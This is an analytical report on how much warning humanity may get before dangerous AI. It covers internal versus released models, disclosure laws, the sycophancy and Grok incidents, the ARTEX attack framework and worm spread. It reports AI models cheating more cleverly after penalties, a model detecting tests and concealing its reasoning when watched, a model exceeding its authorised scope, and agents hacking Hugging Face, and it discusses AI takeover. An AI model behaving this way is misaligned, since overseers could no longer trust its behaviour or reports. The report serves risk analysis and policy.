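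Superficial fixes may be a particular problem in AI because developers train behaviour instead of writing it line by line. According to Christiano and Wiblin, models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead.

A system that has harmful aims and can hide them might stop showing any sign of them. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that they were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. Both findings make Astra's good behaviour in tests less reassuring, though neither shows that it had hidden aims.

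### Why some warning is still likely

A model's faults are hard to hide when it has many users. Suppose 100,000 organisations use a model, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of exposing a dangerous tendency. On average, ten will expose it each year, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. Even a very careful system would have trouble avoiding every mistake at that scale.

This reply is strong for faults that appear at random. It is weaker for a tendency to behave well under observation, which all copies of a model would probably share. Having many copies also gives a harmful plan more chances to succeed. At 80% reliability per step, the 20-step plan succeeds only 1.2% of the time, but among 100 independent attempts there is a 69% chance that at least one succeeds. People would probably see failed attempts before a successful one, but they might have to respond after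 only the first few.

Measurements can also provide a warning before any accident. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, said that METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest single influence on its new forecasts. thezvi quotes one of the group's forecasters, Eli Lifland, who had expected an AI that could take over AI research to arrive in about 2030 and now expected it in 2027. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that occurred.

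But this warning may have come late. Lifland was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. If that happened, even twelve months would be only half the time needed for the 24-month response in the worked example. thezvi argues that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving. Waiting for outside confirmation made the evidence more persuasive but left less time to act.

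A series of ambiguous warnings can be convincing even if no single one is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a dangerous system is near, and each incident is twice as likely if one is. Four independent incidents raise the probability to 64%. But if an incident occurs every four months, the fourth comes a year after the first. In the example with a 28-month warning interval, only 16 months would then remain for a response that takes 24.

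### What Christiano said in November 2026

Christiano set out his current view in the Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto over three evenings starting 9 November 2026, and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He leads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what their creators want. He is also on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but spoke only for himself.

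He began the first lecture by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He stressed that no quantitative model exists for estimating this risk. He felt that the chance would be about 50% if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped it would be much lower because people would not take the very fastest route, but he thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

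Christiano expected much of the risk to come later in the three years, but saw a meaningful risk even within the next six to twelve months. In the interview, as thezvi quotes it, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He described the risk over that year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

He told Patel that he had been most obviously wrong about the speed of AI progress, which had been much faster than he anticipated, and that this was already true a year earlier. He had changed his mind further in the previous two months because of METR's study of Anthropic and how well AI systems were doing at research in mathematics and computer science.

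BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's argument from the second lecture. Christiano said AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, which he called "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. He asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. He acknowledged that this research is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it. According to Infobae, he had raised his estimate of the probability of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on data in which he had low confidence.

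His estimate of the danger itself may not have risen in those two months. Infobae reports that in September he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three. His remark to Patel could describe the same estimate, since 4% is closer by ratio to 10% than to 1%. A 15% chance within three years would also be a high risk by ordinary standards.

He still thought that weaker systems come first and reveal some of the danger. In the first lecture, he said that recent events were roughly what people might expect shortly before something really bad happened. thezvi writes that, except for the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016.

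He doubts that people will make good use of the warnings. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to notice when things were starting to go wrong and to respond appropriately. He can therefore accept the argument's first three premises and still expect a catastrophe, because he doubts the fourth.

His forecast also fits badly with a slow takeoff as he defined it in 2018. If, after years of ordinary growth, superintelligence arrived within a year and output doubled in the next, the takeoff would count as fast by his test. The interview raises the possibility of ten years of progress taking place in a single year, and even that progress could be continuous.

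### When gradual progress does give a usable warning

Gradual progress helps only if intermediate systems are around long enough for people to study them and respond. Ten intermediate models that appear a month apart give people less time than three that appear a year apart. A developer can provide more time by waiting between models, even if it could build the next one immediately.

Weaker systems also need the chance to fail in ways that reveal dangerous behaviour. Testers cannot see what a model would do with access to a company's computers if it only answers questions. Honeypot tests would have to offer realistic access, and testers would have to record failed attempts as well as those that cause harm. Such tests work best when models attempt dangerous actions before they have the skill to complete them, as in the first rows of the 20-step example.

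Once a failure appears, the developer has to find its cause before building a much stronger system. If it cannot, it has to hold back the next model. A fix that works only on the current model may be worse than none, because it removes a visible symptom and the developer still does not know whether the next model will have the same fault.

People also need the means to act on what they learn. Christiano doubts that AI companies could slow down safely at present, because their security is too weak. If a company delayed a dangerous model, someone might steal it, and the company would then be racing against the thief.

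Governments could lack the time to respond even after a warning that nobody disputes. Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, interviews Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the security firm Gladstone AI. They expect an AI incident with a death toll to bring the American and Chinese presidents together to negotiate a halt. Jeremie Harris's example is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. But he says the United States does not have the technology to confirm that China has stopped. If that technology took two years to develop and work began only after the incident, a verified halt would be at least two years away. Each month of work completed beforehand would shorten the delay by a month.

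## The lead of internal models over released ones

Governments can also lose time before they start to negotiate. An *internal model* is one that a developer uses but has not released. The strongest models usually stay internal for some time, so officials who judge AI by the models they can buy see what developers had some months ago. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says outsiders struggle to tell how fast AI is improving because most of the research happens inside the leading companies.

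### From training to release

A developer normally trains a model, tests it and lets its own staff use it. The developer may then give *restricted access* to a few organisations before a *general release* to the public. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. A developer can stop at any of these stages, and staff sometimes use an early version before training has finished.

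GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and came out in March 2023. OpenAI has said in one place that the safety work in between took six months, and in another that it took eight. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the people it amazed were using a weaker model than the one OpenAI already had.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, Anthropic gave access to selected partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. It decided against a general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

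*GPT 6*, a commentator's page, estimates that GPT-6 Astra finished pre-training, the first main stage of training, around July 2026. This is weak evidence, but if it is right, OpenAI launched the model only one to two months later, on 3 September. Even at launch, a limited set of organisations got the model first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

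METR's November study of Anthropic covered three recent unreleased models, whose training dates The Indian Express reports.

| Model | Earliest date | Outside access by 5 November 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended August 2022 | General, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use 24 February 2026 | Restricted, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Pre-training ended about July 2026 | Restricted at first, 3 September 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
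| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests by September 2026 | None, shelved | No end date |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training ended July 2026 | None | At least 3 months |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | Training ended August–September 2026 | None | At least 1 month |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Training ended September–October 2026 | None | Up to 2 months so far |

Some of these gaps start at the end of training and others at first use, so they are not strictly comparable. An average over the released models would also be too short, because it would leave out every model that is still unreleased or never will be released.

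An unreleased model isn't necessarily ahead of the public ones. METR's list also includes a model from 2022, which better models must have overtaken long ago. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, including Model 2. The lead that matters is the time until the public gets a model at least as capable. For Model 2, that could be much shorter than the time it stays unreleased.

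People who can study only models with published weights are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these models were, on average, about three months behind the best released models. The estimate is a year old and doesn't include the lead of internal models. If the best internal model were two months ahead of the best released one, researchers who need a model's weights to examine its internal activity would be studying models about five months behind the best internal one.

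### How much progress a delay hides

Suppose a developer releases every model six months after finishing it. If capability doubles every four months, its best internal model is one and a half doublings ahead of its best released one, or about 2.8 times as capable. If the pace then doubles, as METR estimates has roughly happened at Anthropic, the same six-month delay produces a lead of three doublings, or a factor of eight, which would have taken a year to build at the old pace. The developer would have to cut the delay to three months to keep the lead at its original size.

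The delay also leaves outsiders less time to respond. In the worked example with a four-month doubling time, outsiders who get the warning only when the model is released have 22 months instead of 28, so a 24-month response finishes two months late. At twice the pace, they have eight months instead of 14.

A fixed delay hides even more progress when each doubling is faster than the last. With the average estimates for a fully automated feedback loop, the developer reaches the containment threshold after about 14 months. The best released model at that point was finished six months earlier, when capability had doubled only about two and a half times. Outsiders judging by that model would think that four and a half doublings remained, although the developer had already reached the threshold.

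Released models can also give a misleading impression of the pace. thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have seen a single step up at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. That reading no longer holds once the internal models are included. Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 system card, and METR got 1.9 because it added newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae.

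In the worked example, seven doublings take 16.5 months at 1.7 times the old pace and 14.7 months at 1.9 times. Underestimating the pace by this much makes the estimate less than two months too long, so a six-month delay in seeing the models would matter more.

### What outsiders can learn without a release

A developer can publish a warning about a model without releasing it. Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos Preview, and its August risk report described Model 2 within about six weeks of the end of training. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily for coding, AI agent work and data generation. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes the model as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Outsiders who read Anthropic's report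 therefore learned of these capabilities much sooner than those who waited for a product.

But such reports soon go out of date. This one came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic publishes a new edition every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). On that schedule, the newest information in this report will be four to seven months old when the next one appears.

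Outside reviews can be further behind internal models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February.

Sometimes the developer doesn't have the information either. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that by the company's own account, one of its models' hacking incidents happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught these incidents. That may be too harsh, but the timing suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt another to check its own records.

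Even a general release may not reveal an important ability. Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable general-access model in July 2026, has filters that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to the older, weaker Opus 4.8. As a result, Anthropic reports, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The filters are meant to prevent misuse, but they also mean that ordinary users would learn little about the cyber skills of Anthropic's best models by trying Fable 5.

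Users may also have no reason to notice an improvement. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argues that models had become good enough for the average question, while the largest advances were in coding agents, which most journalists and policymakers never use. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, suggests that AI companies also use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as members of the public do. The figure is loose, but large numbers of agents working together can do things that no single user would see.

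### Why developers hurry and why they wait

Competition and revenue push developers to release models early. A released model brings in money for more chips, and a developer that waits may lose customers to a rival with a similar model. Investors also want to see sales, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026.

Safety testing and security concerns can lengthen the lead by delaying releases. Axios reported in August that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached a critical level of cyber capability. Limited computing capacity can also delay a release, since chips that serve customers are not available for research. A model may be too expensive to sell widely but still worth using inside the company.

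The feedback loop in AI research could make that last reason much stronger. The more a model speeds up research, the more its developer gains from keeping the computing power for its own staff. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that companies have strong incentives to use their most capable systems internally for work that is too strategically important or too risky to expose. A developer might then release weaker models for revenue and keep the best ones for itself, and the public could see steady progress while the internal lead grew.

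The few cases with known dates do not show which pressures are stronger. Mythos Preview and Astra reached outsiders much sooner than GPT-4 did, which suggests that competition has shortened the delay before outside access. But Mythos Preview went only to partners, and GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's three recent internal models had not been released at all.

### When a delay helps

Delaying a model's release lengthens the warning interval for harms that require public access. From August 2022, OpenAI recruited outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4. The early version could help with tasks such as planning attacks. The version OpenAI launched was much safer in most cases, though people could still get around its protections. The partners given Mythos Preview could look for flaws in their software before the public had access to the model. If criminals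 need a released model to cause a particular harm, each month of delay gives defenders another month to prepare, unless someone steals the model or a rival releases a similar one.

The same delay does not postpone harm from a model already in use inside the company. Kwon and Casper explain that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than released ones. Staff may use a version trained to comply with any request, and may let it change the company's code or start training runs. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so they did damage outside the company without being released.

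Testing has to happen before internal use to prevent harms from that use, and the time available can be very short. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of Mythos Preview before letting staff use the model widely. This was its first such review, and it reports finding some problems in its safety processes only after internal use had begun. Partners got the model six weeks later, so early testing protected Anthropic's own systems far less than it protected theirs.

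OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face hack. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says Astra models must now pass alignment tests before internal use and then go through a period of restricted use before most staff can run them as coding agents. OpenAI also monitors the models whenever they use tools, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

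California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect a year later, have nearly identical rules on internal use. Large developers must explain publicly how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter.

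Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to assessing serious risks throughout a model's life, but they have to write a detailed report on a model only if they put it on the market.

| Rule | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information on internal models | Confidential quarterly summary | Confidential quarterly summary | Mainly a high-level safety framework |
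| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | At any stage of a model's life |
| Who decides whether a change to a model matters | The developer | The developer | The developer |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both shorten the deadline for incident reports to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. This helps little if the developer has not noticed the incident. The maximum penalty is one million dollars under SB 53 and three million for repeat violations under the RAISE Act, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

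Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules, the first of which concerns the models they cover. Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use, so a developer could treat a model as an experiment while much of the company depends on it. The EU's AI Act probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and exempts only those built purely for scientific research, but important boundaries remain untested. A proposed US federal law would ban the use of models that have not met its requirements, but only once they leave the developer's custody.

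Another gap arises because developers assess systems at fixed points, while the systems change continuously. In the paper's example, a developer assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, yet no single change was large enough to require disclosure under the developer's own criteria. Quarterly summaries limit how long such changes go unreported, but they become less useful as progress speeds up. Between summaries, capability grows by a factor of about 1.7 if it doubles every four months, and about 2.8 if it doubles every two months.

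The third gap is that regulators cannot independently find out which internal models exist or what they can do. The state laws require summaries of test results but not the results themselves, and provide no way to verify the summaries. New York, unlike California, will require developers to register, but the register will not list their internal models. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

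Chan and colleagues suggest that developers give governments and outside auditors standard measures, such as the share of research done by AI and how fast algorithms are improving. Developers would also report incidents and explain how they decide to widen a model's internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could reveal a problem months before a release or a risk report does. How soon others learn of the problem would depend on how much the evaluators are allowed to publish. Judging by Anthropic's redactions to METR's study, that could be little.

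## How fast harm can spread after a model is released

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can see what it does, but its faults can also harm them. How fast the harm spreads depends on how many people use the model, how often it acts without a person checking, whether everyone runs the same version, and how long the developer takes to fix or withdraw it.

### What sets the speed

For a fault that appears at random, a rough estimate is

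harmful outcomes = users × uses per day × chance of harm per use × days until the fix

Suppose 10 million people each ask a model ten questions a day, and one answer in a million does serious harm. That makes 100 harmful answers a day, so if the developer takes five days to fix the fault, there will be 500 in total. Now suppose each person instead has an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day on its own, with the same chance of harm at each step. The agents would cause 500 harmful outcomes in 72 minutes. Having a person approve every step would catch some mistakes and slow the agent down.

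The formula treats each harm as separate, so it does not fit programs that spread themselves, where each infected computer can infect others.

If the same 10 million people were split evenly among ten independently built models, a fault in one model would affect only a million of them. But ten models would probably have more faults than one, so variety limits the worst failure more than it reduces the total harm. A shared version is also easier to repair, because one fix protects everybody.

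### Hosted models and open weights

A *hosted* model runs on computers its developer controls, and people use it over the internet. The developer can replace it for everyone within hours, block particular users or switch it off. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can recall the copies. Roetzer, of the Marketing AI Institute, made this point in 2025 after OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to a hosted model.

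The developer of an open model can still publish a corrected version. If users replace half of the remaining faulty copies each month, under 2% are left after six months. That may be good enough for a fault that harms the users themselves, since they want the correction. A corrected version does not work if the fault is that the model helps with break-ins, because attackers will keep the old copy.

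Even when a model is hosted, its developer can only partly reverse the release. The developer cannot undo what people have already done on the model's advice or retrieve data that the model has leaked, and it can no longer withdraw the model if someone steals the weights.

### Two faulty updates and their reversal

Two incidents from 2025 show how long it takes to reverse a change to a hosted model. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In July, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The times below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and a statement by xAI.

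| Stage | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| Change goes live | Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | Monday 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time |
| Company recognises the problem | By Sunday 27 April | Morning of Tuesday 8 July |
| First countermeasure | New instructions to the model, late on Sunday | Bot switched off at about 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday |
| Full correction | Return to the earlier version, 28 to 29 April | Faulty instructions deleted by Friday 11 July |
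| From start to first countermeasure | Three to four days | About 16 hours |

OpenAI took most of this time to notice the problem. The night its staff recognised the fault, they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Restoring the earlier version took about another 24 hours, partly because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the earlier version first and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

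Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's other tests looked good, none of its launch tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI went ahead and later called this the wrong decision.

A longer trial with more users might not have revealed the fault. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, so a trial that measured whether users liked the model was badly suited to finding it. After the launch, though, users widely reported the fault, including cases in which ChatGPT supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

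OpenAI did not say how many people used the faulty version. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Even if each person used it on only one random day a week, roughly 200 million would have used it between Friday and Sunday. Most probably got nothing worse than flattery, but restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

According to xAI, the Grok incident was caused by an update to the software around the model. The update added outdated instructions to match the tone of the posts the bot was answering and not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, so the bot repeated the extremism it found in a thread. Tests of the underlying model could not have found this fault, because the model had not changed.

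xAI's staff saw the replies in the morning, so at least three hours passed before they switched the bot off. That stopped new posts but left the old ones online. xAI was still working to remove them that evening, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports. xAI gave no figure for how many people saw them. Grok's replies were public, so people could come across them without ever using the bot.

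The 16-hour figure may also be too low. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that users had noticed antisemitic posts over "the last couple days". xAI says its own experiments traced the behaviour to the later update, but a brief software error was also less embarrassing for the company than a deliberate change. If the weekend's instructions contributed, the harmful period lasted days.

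### How fast people and companies adopt AI

ChatGPT reached 500 million weekly users less than two and a half years after its launch. Companies have adopted AI more slowly. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to two August 2026 publications, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would have quadrupled in that time.

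McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Results can lag even where people use AI heavily. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

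Harm can occur before these results appear. A company that gives an agent access to its customer records risks a leak from that day on, even if the agent never earns it any money.

### The argument that slow diffusion leaves time to adapt

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case for expecting gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a normal technology can still be important. They use the title as a description of current AI, a prediction for the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

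They separate the invention of a method from its effects on society. In slides on the paper, Narayanan uses language models as an example of an invention and a code editor that uses AI as an example of a product. People then start making simple apps with such products, and eventually they change what they do, for instance by having software made just for themselves. He sees a big gap between models and products, because a test of a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

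Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag capability by decades in areas where mistakes can cause serious harm, because there is a limit to how fast organisations and regulators can change. A hospital, for example, might have to test a diagnostic system on its own patients, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for errors. If that takes ten years, people have that long to find faults and write rules, even if the underlying models improve every few months.

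*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* later restated the argument. By then, hundreds of millions of people had started to use AI, but the guide argues that people can get access to a tool instantly and still need time to integrate it meaningfully into their work. It also explains why it was hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*, which makes fundamentally different assumptions about how technology affects society.

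The figures for companies fit this argument fairly well, but the GPT-4o update shows that slow diffusion gives people time only before they first depend on a product. After that, every update reaches all users at once. People took years to adopt ChatGPT, but the new version reached all of them within two days. A hospital that spent ten years approving a system could receive a faulty version overnight unless it insisted on testing each update first.

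*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It focuses mainly on adversaries who speed up their attacks while defenders slow down.

### Why attackers can adopt AI faster

Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe do not apply to attackers. A criminal group does not need a regulator's approval or have to reorganise a large workforce. It can also use an unreliable tool, because failed attempts do it little harm. A bank would never rely on an agent that succeeds only 1% of the time, but a criminal who uses one to attack 1,000 companies still breaks into about ten.

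ARTEX is a test of this reply. It is an *agentic offensive framework*, a program that directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Its developer published it in July 2026 and said it was for authorised security testing. By August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers were using it in industries from finance and health care to energy and defence. It let people with little technical skill attack several targets at once, and some intrusions went from the choice of a target to high-level access in under three hours.

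ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Cheap DeepSeek models were the most common on the attackers' systems that analysts examined, partly because they showed no sign of refusing when the attacker described the work as security testing. Stricter safeguards on one company's hosted model would therefore do little to stop an attacker who could switch to another.

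The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied and modified it. About a month later, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, so the count is a measure of the program's spread, not of the number of attacks. The FBI published its notice on 13 November, roughly three months after the first known attacks.

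The known damage was serious but far from catastrophic. Attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In October they compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, which the FBI's notice says "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Four days later the FBI described this access as attempted sign-ins, according to Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026). Some of those attempts may have failed, so the number of victims could be much lower.

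CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig's *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected. Neither source establishes how many of these break-ins the same attackers would have managed without AI.

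CISA's alert partly supports the normal-technology view. The frameworks use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, and only the speed and number of attacks have changed. The defences are familiar too, such as installing security updates promptly, using sign-in methods that resist phishing and giving each account as little access as possible.

But defenders have to put these measures in place across whole organisations, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that kind of change to be slow. Slow diffusion can therefore help the attacker in cybersecurity. Attackers started using ARTEX within about a month of its release, while a company may need much longer just to replace an old system that no longer gets security updates.

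Obscurity also protects companies less than it used to. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers were once scarce and concentrated on valuable targets. Cheap AI agents can now examine a small company's forgotten websites and old code just as closely. He advises organisations to remove every service and connection they do not need, so they have less to defend.

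These frameworks favour speed over stealth, which gives defenders one advantage for now. The frameworks produce bursts of activity that monitoring software can detect, and they are likely to enter decoy systems that defenders set up as traps. An attacker could make the agents harder to detect, but that would probably slow them down and give defenders more time.

Detection helps only if someone acts on it. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a working system offline can take an hour. Some intruders go from first entry to stealing data in minutes. CISA advises organisations to choose in advance who may isolate a system, and to approve, test and rehearse the steps they would take. Staff could then act within minutes, but their managers would have to accept that a false alarm will sometimes shut down a working system.

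## Computer worms and trading failures that outran human response

Even staff who can isolate a system within minutes are sometimes too slow. In several computer worm outbreaks and trading failures since 2001, programs did much of their damage before anyone understood what was happening. Researchers and regulators later reconstructed these cases in enough detail to compare how fast the damage grew with how fast people could act.

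### How a scanning worm spreads

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. A scanning worm finds computers to infect by sending probes to internet addresses, often at random. When a probe reaches a computer with a security flaw the worm can exploit, the worm copies itself there, and the new copy starts sending probes too.

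Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, describe this growth with an equation that epidemiologists also use for infectious diseases. Let i be the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected. Then

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

The contact rate β is the number of vulnerable computers that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. Growth is proportional to i because every infected machine sends probes, and to 1 − i because only uninfected machines can still catch the worm. The solution is an S-shaped *logistic* curve,

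i(t) = e^(β(t−T)) / (1 + e^(β(t−T)))

where T is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable computers. Early on, 1 − i is close to 1, and the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / β.

If the worm picks addresses at random, β = r × N / 2³², where r is the number of probes each infected machine sends per second, N is the number of vulnerable computers, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm with 360,000 vulnerable computers and ten probes a second, which makes β about 3 per hour. An infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to find a vulnerable one, and infections double about every 14 minutes.

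Starting from one machine, such a worm needs about 2.7 hours to infect the first 1% of vulnerable computers, but only another hour and a half to reach half of them. Someone watching the total would see little happening for most of that time. Chance also matters while few computers are infected. In the simulations, the worm infected an average of 55% of vulnerable computers after four hours, but about 80% in the worst cases. Moore and colleagues therefore advise against designing defences for the average outbreak.

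### Code Red and Slammer

Much of the best data on real worms comes from CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego. Its researchers monitored unused internet addresses, where almost any traffic was likely to come from a worm probing addresses at random. They studied Code Red, which spread in July 2001 through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Slammer, which spread in January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software.

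| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft releases the patch | 18 June 2001 | 24 July 2002 |
| Main outbreak begins | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 |
| Time available to install the patch | 31 days | 185 days |
| Computers infected | More than 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Early doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Time to infect most of its victims | Less than 14 hours | Less than 10 minutes |

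The Code Red count comes from *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, which also gives an estimated cost of more than $2.6 billion for the worm and its later strains. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), measured Slammer's growth. The 37-minute doubling time for Code Red is from IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet*.

Slammer was faster mainly because it fitted into a single 404-byte message and did not need to wait for a reply. Moore, Paxson and colleagues explained that each copy could send probes as fast as its processor and network connection allowed. After about three minutes, the worm was sending 55 million probes a second. By then its growth had slowed because it was clogging the networks it spread through.

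If an operator had noticed each worm when it had infected 1,000 machines, Code Red would have taken about five more hours to reach its final size and Slammer less than a minute, assuming both kept their early doubling times. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, concluded that human response was ineffective. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines and airline flights.

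Administrators needed to act before the outbreaks. After Code Red struck, most affected computers were patched within 16 days, according to *Internet Quarantine*, although thousands were still unpatched six weeks later. Most administrators could therefore have installed the patch in the 31 days before the outbreak if they had treated it as urgent. But a patch is an ambiguous warning, because administrators receive many patches and most flaws never lead to a major worm.

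### How quickly filtering has to begin

Installing a patch on every computer is slow, so Moore and colleagues studied how well networks could contain a worm by blocking its traffic. One method, *address blacklisting*, blocks all messages from machines known to be infected. The other, *content filtering*, blocks any message that contains the worm's recognisable code.

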